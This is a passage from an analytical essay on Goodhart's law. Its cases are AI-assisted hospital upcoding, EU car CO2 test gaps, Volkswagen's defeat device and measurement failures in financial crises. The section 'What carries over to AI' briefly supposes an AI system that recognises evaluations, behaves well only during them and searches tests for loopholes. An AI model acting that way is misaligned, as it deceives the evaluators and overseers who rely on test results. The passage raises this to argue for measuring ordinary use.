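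The Association's staff don't attribute all of this to AI or to exaggeration. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that Razia Hashmi, the Association's vice president of clinical affairs, conceded that there "may be an element of correct coding" but considered upcoding (billing for more severe illness than the patient had) more likely.

Hospitals were also upcoding long before they had AI. Trilliant Health cites an estimate that inpatient upcoding added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019, compared with earlier coding practices. Human coders with the same incentives had therefore already created a large proxy gap, and the new software may have added much less to it.

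### Six health systems that bought scribes

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association says it also reviewed hospitals known to use AI and often saw sharp rises in complex diagnoses, but it gives a before-and-after figure for only one of them. Trilliant Health selected hospitals by AI adoption instead of by growth in codes. It examined outpatient billing from 2018 to 2024 at six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. The company advises hospitals, insurers and drugmakers, so it has clients on both sides of billing disputes. The table gives the share of visits billed at the top two levels.

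| System | Established patients, 2018 | 2024 | New patients, 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

Every system billed for more complex visits, but this design can't show that scribes were the reason. It has no comparison group and doesn't separate the years before adoption from the years after. Most of the adoption came late in the period, and in 2021 new national rules changed how doctors choose billing codes for these visits. Trilliant Health's earlier research found that code 99214, the second-highest level for established patients, rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits in physician offices between 2018 and 2023. Much of the increase in the six systems might have happened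 without AI.

Trilliant Health thinks better documentation is the likely cause. It argues that fraud on this scale would require a conspiracy between vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. I don't find this convincing, because inflated codes don't require fraud. If six health systems separately buy software that looks for billable conditions, and nobody buys software that looks for mistaken ones, their codes can all drift upwards without anyone intending to deceive. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, comes close to this view in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*, where she says the outcome depends on how the tools "are tuned".

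### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association, whose members receive the disputed payments, says that patients really are sicker. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an ageing population, more chronic disease and the transfer of simpler cases to outpatient care. These trends could explain a slow rise at most hospitals, but not why a maternity diagnosis tripled at some hospitals in three years and hardly changed at others.

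The fact sheet also cites a rise of about 5% in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, and calls the index a standard measure of how sick patients are. But hospitals calculate the index from diagnosis-related groups, which depend on the same codes whose accuracy is in question. The index would rise whether patients became sicker or hospitals only recorded them as sicker.

The argument that earlier records were incomplete is stronger. Vendors also make this argument, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), and they have an obvious interest in it. If doctors used to leave out conditions they were treating, hospitals were underpaid, and higher codes bring the proxy closer to the goal. The maternity data are partly consistent with this, since the hospitals with the fastest growth started at about half the rate of the others.

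Hospitals add that insurers inflate codes too. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run health plans for members of the public Medicare programme, and the government pays the insurers more for members with more recorded illness. The American Hospital Association cites a 2025 report by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, as finding that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. That is about 17 times the $2.3 billion that the insurers' association links to hospital coding. The insurers' upcoding suggests that the payment rule causes the problem, since organizations on both sides exaggerate illness when doing so raises their payments, but it doesn't make the hospitals' codes any more accurate.

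### Telling better records from inflated ones

Suppose 80 of every 1,000 mothers at a hospital have anemia, and its doctors record the diagnosis for 40 of them. If new software raises the count to 80, every diagnosis could be right, but if it raises the count to 120, at least 40 must be wrong. Claims data show how many mothers were diagnosed but not how many have anemia, so someone has to check the patients' records to see whether the diagnoses are right.

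The insurer's audit covered only mothers who had the diagnosis, so it could find false cases but not missed ones. A fairer audit would also sample mothers without the diagnosis, at hospitals with and without AI tools, before and after adoption. Independent doctors would judge each case from blood tests and symptoms, without knowing who wrote the note. Better records would reduce missed cases and leave the share of valid diagnoses about the same or higher, whereas inflated coding would lower that share.

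Scribes make such audits easier. Trilliant Health points out that they leave a time-stamped record of each visit, which an auditor can compare with the bill. The record would show how long a visit lasted and whether anyone mentioned a condition, but not whether the condition mattered. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate but some have no influence on a patient's care, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026). Payment can therefore stop reflecting care even when a diagnosis is true, if the condition needs no treatment.

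Another test would use outcomes, since patients in a higher severity tier have usually needed longer stays and more treatment. If patients whom software moves into that tier need about as much care as those already there, the software is detecting real severity. If their needs resemble those of patients in the tier below, the code has become a less reliable sign of severity.

A University of Minnesota study should show how much scribes change billing, but because it relies on claims, it may not show whether any higher codes are correct. It uses nationwide Medicare data to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes, and tries to separate the effect of seeing more patients from the effect of billing higher codes (McDill, 2026). The National Institute for Health Care Management Foundation is supporting the work, which the researchers plan to finish in December 2026.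 No results seem to be out yet.

### Software on both sides

Some insurers already use software to lower the code on a bill automatically, which the industry calls downcoding. Cigna planned to start such a policy in October 2025. The American Hospital Association complains that these programmes cut payments without anyone reading the medical record, and that insurers often reverse the cuts when hospitals appeal. If so, the insurers' software also works from the billing code rather than the patient's condition.

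This can give hospitals that never exaggerated a reason to buy AI tools. In a simple example, two clinics each have 100 visits, 50 of them complex. The first has no AI tools and records 40 visits as complex, while the second uses them and records 60. An insurer that can't tell which codes are wrong lowers one in six of the complex codes from each clinic. It then pays the second clinic for 50 complex visits, which is the right total, but pays the first for only about 33. If a complex visit is worth $40 more, the first clinic is underpaid by about $670, up from $400 before the insurer acted. Its easiest remedy is to buy the same tools.

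As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the correction penalizes anyone who doesn't exaggerate. The insurer also has to pay for software, and no patient receives better care.

When a hospital buys an AI scribe to save its doctors time, any unwarranted rise in billing codes is a side effect, and the failure is purely causal. Once the hospital learns which conditions pay more and chooses software that finds them, it is influencing the insurer's proxy for its own benefit, so the failure becomes adversarial as well. Codes rise the same way in both cases, but an adversary responds to countermeasures. When an insurer starts to question anemia diagnoses in patients who had no transfusion, the hospital can record the blood tests more fully or turn to a different diagnosis.

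People on several sides expect the contest to grow. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson institute told Axios that AI is amplifying "all of the adversarial processes in the system" and that nobody has an incentive to use it to reduce friction. Hannah Neprash, who co-leads the Minnesota study, calls the contest "the AI coding wars". It isn't clear who is ahead. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports that hospitals believe they are losing, while insurers' data show costs still rising.

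### A slow rise or a jump at each hospital?

Luke Chalker, then at Blue Health Intelligence, told TechTarget that anemia coding showed "a massive step-change growth at facilities". The published averages for complex admissions look much smoother. Wennberg and colleagues compared the 10% of hospitals where the share of complex admissions grew most with the other 90%.

| Quarter | Fastest-growing 10% | Other 90% | Difference in points |
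|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | 46.8% | 51.2% | −4.4 |
| Autumn 2022 | 49.9% | 53.1% | −3.2 |
| Spring 2023 | 51.4% | 52.0% | −0.6 |
| Autumn 2023 | 54.2% | 53.5% | +0.7 |
| Spring 2024 | 55.1% | 52.5% | +2.6 |
| Autumn 2024 | 58.4% | 53.8% | +4.6 |
| Early 2025 | 59.8% | 55.4% | +4.4 |

The complex share rose by 13.1 percentage points at the fastest-growing hospitals and by 4.2 at the others, but both figures compare a spring quarter with a winter one, and the share tends to be higher in winter. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2025, the increases were 9.5 and 2.0 points.

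Selecting hospitals for their growth could also exaggerate the contrast, because the group will tend to include some that started unusually low or ended unusually high by chance. That alone can produce a group that starts as far below the others as it later rises above them, as this one does. But random quarterly noise would mainly affect the first and last quarters, and the difference moved fairly steadily throughout. Most of the change therefore looks real, although some of it came in 2022, before AI tools were widespread.

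As with German petrol margins, a smooth average doesn't rule out sudden local jumps. If each hospital's complex share jumped by 13 points when it switched on new software, and hospitals switched at an even pace over the 11 quarters after spring 2022, the average would rise by about 1.2 points a quarter, which is almost exactly the average rate in the data.

To separate the two, researchers would need each hospital's data over time, aligned to the date it adopted AI. The nearest published figure covers only one facility. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association says complexity there rose by 6.7% after the facility announced its switch to AI, compared with 0.9% at other facilities in the state. One facility could easily be unusual, and before-and-after totals don't show how quickly complexity rose.

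National figures might still accelerate as adoption spreads. Pearson said in April 2026 that she expected a "hockey stick" increase, but that there were not yet good data for 2025. The insurers' September analysis covers that year, but its growth rates for bowel surgery compare only the first quarter of 2023 with the last quarter of 2025, so they would be the same whether the increase was steady or came late.

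## Car emissions tests from 2001 to 2026, a slow gap and a sudden scandal

Hospitals and insurers can argue about billing codes partly because nobody has measured how ill the patients really were, but for European cars, researchers have measured both the proxy and the goal for more than two decades. The proxy is the carbon dioxide (CO2) that a new car emits in an official laboratory test, and the goal is low emissions on the road. The gap between them grew slowly for about 15 years. The better-known Volkswagen scandal concerned a different pollutant and erupted within days. AI played no part in either case.

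### From the laboratory to the road

In the official test, a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds while the car stands on rollers. The rollers have to resist the wheels as much as air and road would, so engineers first let the car coast down on an outdoor track to measure that resistance. Until 2017 the speed pattern was the New European Driving Cycle, which regulators had last amended in the 1990s. Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues note in *From Laboratory to Road* (2015) that the cycle was not developed to measure fuel consumption or CO2.

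Carmakers came under more pressure to lower this number in 2009, when the European Union replaced voluntary commitments with binding targets for the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The official average, which had been falling by about 1% a year, then fell by 3% to 4% a year. Carmakers met the 2015 target of 130 grams per kilometre two years early.

In 2012, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, began comparing official CO2 values with fuel use on the road. A litre of petrol or diesel releases a nearly fixed amount of CO2, so fuel use and distance are enough to calculate a car's emissions. The first comparison used records of 28,000 cars from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log their fuel and mileage. A later edition, *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), used data on about 1.3 million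 cars from 15 sources in eight countries, including fuel cards, company fleets and car magazines. It expresses the gap as a percentage of the official value, so a car rated at 100 grams per kilometre that emits 140 on the road has a gap of 40%.

Drivers who log their fuel may not be typical. Some probably drive gently to save money, and others sign up because their fuel bills annoy them. A constant bias would shift the level of the gap, but only a bias that grew year after year could create a trend. Every source showed the gap increasing.

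### Fifteen years of slow growth

| New cars of | Official test | Road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | All sources | 8% |
| 2013 | Old | All sources | 38% |
| 2016 | Old | All sources | 42%, later revised to 40% |
| 2017 | Old | All sources | 39% |
| 2018 | Old | German drivers | 33% |
| 2018 | New | German drivers | 8% |
| 2022 | New | German drivers | 14% |
| 2021 | New | On-board meters | 18% |
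| 2023 | New | On-board meters | 19% |

*From Laboratory to Road* (Mock, Tietge and colleagues, 2014) gives the 2013 figure. The original 2016 figure is from the 2017 edition, as reported in Wheels Within Wales' *Mileage gap widens between test and true figures*. International Fleet World's *Real-world fleet fuel gap stabilised in run up to WLTP* gives the revised figure. The rows from 2018 onwards leave out plug-in hybrids.

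The gap in the old series grew faster after 2007, but no single year stands out. Mock and colleagues found that the gap for an individual model often increased sharply when it was redesigned, so the gradual rise in the average was partly a sum of these jumps. The same may have been true of hospital coding. After 2015 the gap levelled off. Carmakers may have used up most of the slack in the old test, or the Volkswagen scandal and the approaching new test may have made them more careful. The averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

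Emissions on the road still fell between 2001 and 2017, but only by roughly a third as much as the official figures showed. The official average fell by 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Adding the gap for each year gives about 184 grams on the road in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a fall of 10%. This isn't overoptimization, because emissions on the road did not rise, but they had almost stopped falling by the end. Wheels Within Wales cites an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) in which new cars' emissions fell by nearly 11% in the laboratory after 2012 and by 2% on the road.

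The EU phased in a new test between 2017 and 2020, with more dynamic driving and tighter rules. Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, compared 2018 cars under both tests and found that the gap between official and real-world CO2 values was 32.7% under the old test and 7.7% under the new one. The gap was smaller because the official values rose by about a fifth, not because the cars became cleaner. It then grew again, reaching 14.1% in 2022.

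That growth was probably slower than it first seemed. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, again found a gap of about 8% for 2018 in the German drivers' data, but only 11% to 12% for 2021 to 2023. They assumed slightly less CO2 per litre of fuel than the 2024 paper, which alone would lower 14.1% to between 11% and 12%. The gap stopped growing in the newest data, for 2024.

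The carmakers' trade association, ACEA, had objected to the drivers' data. In e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, it calls the data "not fully representative" and says on-board meters are the only official source. New cars have had to carry these meters since 2021, and the European Environment Agency (EEA) publishes the readings. Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from nearly 8 million cars and found a gap of 19% in 2023, against 12% in the drivers' data. Company cars are a likely reason for the difference. They make up around 60% of new registrations, and in earlier data their gap was about 8 percentage points higher than that of private cars. If that still held, they would account for about 5 of the 7 points.

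### Test flexibilities, technology and driving

Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues estimated what caused the gap in 2014.

| Cause | Share of the gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How carmakers ran the roller test | More than half | The battery's charge at the start |
| How they measured resistance on the track | About a quarter | The choice of tyres and track |
| Technology that saves more in the test | About a tenth | Engines that switch off at stops |
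| Equipment the test leaves out | About a tenth | Air conditioning |

The first two rows are causal Goodhart, since a well-chosen set of tyres lowers the reading without lowering what customers' cars emit. They are also adversarial, because carmakers used the regulator's measure for their own benefit, though mostly within the rules. Mock and colleagues say the test's features allowed artificially low results and that they don't mean to incriminate manufacturers.

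Technology is closer to regressional Goodhart. Suppose a car stands still for a quarter of the test but only a tenth of an ordinary trip. An engine that switches off at stops saves more in the laboratory than on the road. A carmaker that chooses technologies by their laboratory savings tends to pick technologies like this one, even if its engineers aren't trying to exploit the test. By this estimate, causal and adversarial failure accounted for about three quarters of the gap and regressional failure for about a tenth. This fits Garrabrant's view that the regressional kind does the least damage.

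It is uncertain, however, how much of the gap comes from the test's permitted margins. A review, *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, puts their contribution at 10% to 20%. If that means percentage points, the margins explain a quarter to a half of the total gap of about 40%, but if it means a share of the gap, they explain much less.

The review also finds that driving behaviour strongly affects fuel use. This helps explain why there is a gap, but it is a poor explanation for the increase, because drivers in several countries would have had to become more wasteful every year. And the same 2018 cars, with the same drivers, had a gap of 33% when compared with one official value and 8% when compared with another.

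Stronger incentives seem to have widened the gap. In the Netherlands, cars with the lowest official CO2 values qualified for generous tax exemptions. Mock and colleagues found a particularly large gap for those cars and attribute it to the exemptions. Selecting cars for low official values would produce some of the same pattern, as selection may have with the central banks' targets.

Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues also cited a forecast that the new test would cut the gap to about 23% in 2020, and that the gap would then climb to 31% by 2025. The gap did fall and start to grow again, but it was only 19% in 2023, as measured by the meters. Carmakers either learned to exploit the new test more slowly than the forecasters expected or had less room to exploit it.

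### Plug-in hybrids and the assumption about charging

Driving behaviour matters much more for plug-in hybrids, which have a combustion engine and a battery that owners can charge. Their official emissions value depends on the utility factor, the share of distance they are assumed to cover on electricity. According to T&E, the rules set this share at 84% for 2021 to 2023, while the meters showed 27%.

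Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits 170 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. Its official value is 27 grams if the test assumes 84% electric driving, but it emits 124 grams if the actual share is 27%. T&E adds that the engine often starts even in electric mode, so these cars emit 68 grams per kilometre in that mode. This raises the total to about 142 grams, close to the average of 138 that the meters recorded for new plug-in hybrids in 2023, which was about five times the official 28. Díaz and colleagues, who averaged the gaps of individual cars, found that emissions exceeded official values by 265% in 2021 and by 401% in 2023.

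T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* gives 2024 emissions as 145 grams on the road and 24 in the test. The ratio rose from five to six partly because the official value, its denominator, shrank. In grams, the gap grew by a tenth, from 110 to 121.

The official value fell because the formula assigns a higher share of electric driving to cars with a longer battery range. In Autocar Philippines' *Plug-in hybrid cars emit more pollution than official CO2 ratings*, the ICCT's Peter Mock says that longer ranges have not led to more electric driving. This is causal Goodhart without tampering, because carmakers did lengthen the range but owners did not charge their cars more.

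These values count towards carmakers' targets, so a car that emits 145 grams is counted as emitting 24, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. Díaz and colleagues calculate that average official emissions for all new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while real emissions fell by 15%. Among cars with an exhaust pipe, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by only 1%, so fully electric cars produced nearly all of the real improvement.

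The EU had planned to correct the utility factor on 29 November 2026. A day earlier, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), the European Commission proposed freezing it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. Autocar Philippines reports that cars with longer ranges have wider gaps, so the freeze would keep some of the least accurate ratings in place. EU member states and the European Parliament can still object.

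### Volkswagen's six hidden years

Volkswagen's scandal concerned nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs and that diesel engines produce in large amounts. The company had installed software that detected laboratory tests and ran the emission controls fully only during them. The US Environmental Protection Agency made this public on 18 September 2015, and within days Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

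The measurements that led to the discovery were already more than a year old. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) dates the West Virginia University team's first contact about the project to November 2012. The ICCT wanted road tests of diesel cars sold in the United States. The budget was small, about $69,000 according to slides from West Virginia University (2019). The team tested three cars on ordinary roads. One exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

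*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported these results in May 2014, 16 months before the scandal. That October, the ICCT (2014) published a wider analysis of 15 recent diesel cars, covering 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres. California's regulator pursued the American findings.

The gap was even older. The Environmental Protection Agency's notice covered cars from the 2009 model year onwards, so the first of them had been on the road for about six years. By 2011, researchers had also published evidence that diesel cars in Europe emitted unexpectedly high levels of nitrogen oxides.

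Other carmakers' diesels showed the gap too. A later ICCT review covered European diesels from the two generations of emission standards that began in 2009. It found "suspicious" emissions levels in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. By the ICCT's own threshold, "suspicious" means that a car probably had a prohibited device, but it does not prove that the car had one.

### A break in the world or in what people know

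Volkswagen's emissions changed abruptly when the company put the software into its cars, not when the public found out in September 2015. The decision resembles that of the firm in the theoretical example, which switches to gaming when gaming scores better. The change did not show in official results. The news in 2015 did not immediately change emissions either, since a Volkswagen diesel on the road that August emitted just as much in October. Dating the failure from newspaper reports would therefore place it six years too late.

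Independent measurements from before the scandal are the best way to tell these breaks apart. If road tests from 2014 already show the excess, it did not begin in 2015. When nobody measured at the time, it may still be possible to reconstruct the past from old records. The ICCT's 2012 report was the first to quantify the CO2 gap over time, and it found a gap of 21% for cars built in 2010. This might have looked like a sudden failure without drivers' older records, which showed that the gap had been 7% in 2001 and had grown ever since.

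In September 2015, headlines and lawsuits multiplied and Volkswagen's share price fell sharply, but there was no sudden change in pollution, which also suggests that the cars themselves had not changed. A change in the measure can also look like a change in the world, as happened when the EU introduced the new CO2 test.

The size of a scandal is a poor guide to the size of the harm. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), a 2017 study in *Nature* estimated that diesel vehicles emitted 4.6 million tons more nitrogen oxide than laboratory results implied, with trucks and buses producing 76% of the excess. Nearly 70% of the excess from cars and other light vehicles came from the EU. In the United States, where the scandal began, ICCT (2017) reports about 1,100 deaths from excess diesel emissions in 2015. It also reports that heavy vehicles had ten times the impact of light ones,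 which implies that light diesels of all brands caused about 100 of those deaths.

The ICCT reported the CO2 gap almost every year from 2012, and the gap cost the average driver an estimated €400 to €450 a year in extra fuel, but it never caused a comparable scandal. One likely reason is that nearly all carmakers were mostly using flexibilities the rules allowed, so there was no single company to blame.

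### How a discovery can cause a real break

Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value within days, its chief executive resigned within a week, and the company stopped selling the affected diesels in the United States. Diesel's share of new cars in the EU then fell from about half in 2015 to under a third in 2019. Other causes, such as city driving bans and tax changes, also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the scandal caused. Still, the scandal changed what people knew, and real changes in production and jobs followed.

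An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a gap grows from zero by 1 point a year for ten years. Buyers abandon the product once they learn that the gap exceeds their limit, and these limits are spread evenly from 0 to 20 points. If someone publishes the gap every year, 5% of the original buyers leave each year, and half have left after ten years. If nobody measures it until the tenth year, half leave at once.

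The same number of buyers leave in both cases, but in the second the manufacturer has spent ten years building factories for customers who disappear in a few weeks. The real loss could be larger, because people who learn that one official figure was false may stop trusting others, including those of honest firms. (Mortgage ratings before the 2008 crisis are a related case.)

A gap that grows smoothly can therefore lead to a sudden collapse in sales, even when the relationship between proxy and goal has no threshold. Regular measurement would prevent this kind of collapse by spreading the bad news over many years. It helps less when the goal breaks suddenly, because the last measurement before the break may look normal.

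### What carries over to AI

Volkswagen's software worked by distinguishing tests from ordinary driving. An AI system that can recognize an evaluation could likewise behave well only during evaluations, and it might learn to do so in training without an engineer writing the rule. Testers would then need data from ordinary use, which road tests and on-board meters provided for cars. With AI, too, a measure can drift slowly from its goal and people can discover the gap late, because the delay depends only on how rarely someone measures the goal.

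But this kind of gap is unusually easy to trace in cars. CO2 has a physical unit, every driver can calculate it from fuel receipts, and those receipts let researchers reconstruct a decade of history. Nobody has a comparable record of whether a chatbot's advice helped people. If researchers found a gap between a chatbot's measured and actual helpfulness, it might be impossible to find out when it began.

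Future gaps may not widen as slowly as the CO2 gap did. Engineers took more than a decade to widen it, partly because carmakers redesign a model only every few years. An AI system could search a test's rules for loopholes much faster, and a software update can reach every user within days. Regulators could also use AI to check results faster, but only where someone collects data on the goal itself. Even with fuel records from 2001 and a published gap from 2012, Europe did not start replacing the test until 2017.

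## Financial crises in conditions that risk measures had never covered

When financial firms all follow the same measure of risk, their lending and trading can create market conditions that the measure's data never included. European roads, by contrast, stayed much the same while carmakers learned to pass the emissions test. The financial case is extremal Goodhart. It resembles the earlier change-of-regime model, except that the firms themselves push the market past the threshold.

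### Mortgage securities built for a top rating

Before 2008, banks bought thousands of home loans at a time and sold claims on the borrowers' payments in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and the highest lost money only if very many borrowers defaulted. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated each tranche, with AAA as the best grade. The rating was a proxy for the actual goal, safety. Investors accepted low interest on AAA securities, partly because capital rules favored those securities, so a bank earned more if it could sell a larger share of the same loan pool as AAA. Banks also pooled the middle tranches of many deals into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), divided these into tranches again, and obtained AAA ratings for much of the result.

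Suppose a CDO holds 100 mortgage bonds, each with a 5% chance of default, and its top tranche loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 4% chance that house prices fall nationwide. Each bond has a 60% chance of default if they do and a 2.7% chance if they don't. Each bond's overall risk is still 5%, but the top tranche's risk is now about 4%, two million times as high as before. An analyst with records only from years without a nationwide fall would see few defaults and no sign that they move together.

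The rating agencies had records of roughly this kind. The *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by a commission that the US Congress set up, describes a Moody's model that ran each loan through 1,250 scenarios. House prices in these scenarios rose by an average of about 4% a year, and the model gave little weight to a sharp nationwide fall. Prices then fell by more than a quarter. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) compares S&P's assumptions from 2006 with the record of securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) and issued between 2005 and 2007.

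| Original rating | Defaults S&P assumed within three years | Actual defaults by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.1% |
| AA | 0.04% | 8% |
| A | 0.09% | 29% |
| BBB | 0.5% | 56% |
| BBB− | 0.9% | 67% |

CDOs often held securities from the lower rows, so the 60% in the example is realistic. The AAA securities at the top did much better than their reputation suggests. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the inquiry. But by the end of 2009, only about 4% of AAA subprime securities from 2005 to 2007 had lost money or were about to. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) puts the average loss on AAA mortgage securities, excluding CDOs, at 2.3% by 2013.

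Part of the failure came from using a model too simple for the new conditions. An analyst who added a scenario with house prices falling everywhere could have predicted many of the defaults from the same loan data. But lending had also changed. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, found that as lenders sold more of their loans, they increasingly ignored anything they did not have to report to investors. For instance, a lender might stop asking whether a borrower's job was secure. A borrower in 2006 could therefore be riskier than one with the same reported credit score in 1997, and a model fitted to the early years predicted too few defaults in the later ones. Fitting the old data more closely would not have solved this, because the change in lenders' behavior had altered the relationship between credit scores and default risk.

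The failure was partly adversarial. A bank could shop for ratings by asking several agencies for a provisional rating and hiring the most generous. Even when the agencies are honest, the optimizer's curse makes the chosen rating too generous on average. Rating shopping becomes adversarial when banks design securities around an agency's known model, or when an agency relaxes its standards to win business. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that one leading agency often allowed larger AAA tranches than its main model supported. The CDOs that benefited most were later downgraded most severely.

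### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States lost large sums on shares, although the overall market had barely moved when the losses began. These were quantitative funds, which use computer models to trade hundreds of shares at once. They bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so that market-wide rises or falls would hardly affect them.

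Outsiders could not see the funds' positions, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type, which each day buys the previous day's losers and bets against its winners. Before trading costs, it earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007, probably because more and more money was invested in the same opportunities. To keep reporting the same returns, funds had to trade with more borrowed money (leverage). According to CXO Advisory's summary of the paper, the leverage needed for a constant return rose by a factor of 4.5 between 1998 and 2007. The return was the proxy here, and leverage kept it steady while the underlying strategy got worse.

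The table shows the simulated returns and what they would have been at eight-to-one leverage. The last column draws on both the 2007 paper and a follow-up that used records of individual trades.

| Day in August 2007 | Return | With leverage | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.5% | +2% | A large portfolio sold until about 1 pm |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.2% | −5% | Funds with similar holdings lost money and began to sell |
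| Wednesday 8 | −2.8% | −11% | Traders who normally buy from hurried sellers began to withdraw |
| Thursday 9 | −2.9% | −11% | More funds cut their positions |
| Friday 10 | +5.9% | +24% | The selling stopped and prices recovered |

Over the week the strategy lost only 0.4% without leverage, but a fund that had sold on Wednesday or Thursday missed much of the rebound. The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's 2006 record. If daily returns followed a bell curve, a loss that large would happen less than once in 100 billion years, so the bell curve was too simple to describe them.

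A model with heavier tails would still have missed the change in the market. Khandani and Lo ran the same strategy through August 1998, when a large hedge fund was collapsing, and found no sign of stress. A manager who had tested a model against that crisis would have found nothing wrong. By 2007, more funds held the same positions. Khandani and Lo's 2008 follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, quotes the analyst Matthew Rothman, who concluded that the risk models had not allowed for "quant managers/models becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion".

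Crowding and leverage can together produce a threshold break, as a simple example shows. Suppose each fund has 100 of its own money and holds 800 of shares. A 2% fall in prices costs it 16, so to get back to eight-to-one leverage it must sell 112, or 14% of its original holdings. Suppose also that prices fall by 2% when funds sell 14% of everything held in this strategy. If the fund is one of 20 and the others don't sell, its sales lower prices by only 0.1% and the selling soon stops. If all 20 use the same leverage, their sales cause another 2% fall, which forces another round of sales, and the cycle repeats. At four-to-one leverage, prices would stop falling after a total drop of about 3.5% from the same shock. The funds had moved a little closer to the dangerous case each year, and nothing in their daily returns showed when they had reached it.

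The first seller may have needed cash because of mortgage losses. The same spiral could help explain how those losses grew into a global crisis. Khandani and Lo cite Markus Brunnermeier's point that total expected mortgage losses were about equal to the wealth lost when American shares fall by 2% to 3%, which is not an unusual drop.

This reconstruction is indirect, and both papers describe their explanations as tentative. The losses stayed mostly within one type of fund, and traders who could hold their positions for longer profited from the week.

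### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash lasted about half an hour. Two American regulators reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Share prices had been falling all day on worries about Greek debt, and there were already fewer buyers than usual.

At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its software was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume served as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. This is reasonable in ordinary conditions, because heavy trading usually means there are many willing buyers.

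High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions very briefly, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, mostly to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. As volume soared, the software sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours. The price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, and buy orders shrank to less than 1% of their morning level.

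The feedback has a threshold. If each contract the software sells leads to five trades in total, its selling raises volume to about 1.8 times normal. If each leads to ten, volume rises to ten times normal. Above about eleven, volume and selling keep accelerating until something else stops them. This is a simplification, because real traders run out of money and patience, but it shows how a rule could work safely for years and then fail after a modest change in how other programs behaved.

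At 2:45 pm an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling because the programs that normally quote prices for them had shut down. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. By 3 pm most prices were back near their earlier levels.

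The software's rule was too simple, since it ignored price and did not distinguish new buyers from programs that passed the same contracts around. The market also changed regime when those programs, which had supplied most of the trading, stopped. The rule is an example of causal Goodhart too, because the software's own sales raised the trading volume that allowed it to sell more. There was also at least one adversary, the British trader Navinder Sarao, who later pleaded guilty to misleading other traders about demand, on that day and others, by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. How much his orders contributed to the crash is disputed.

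### AI traders that think alike

No AI agents are known to have caused a comparable crash. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a November survey, found no study that records coordination between different firms' agents in a live market, so the case for concern rests on theory and simulation.

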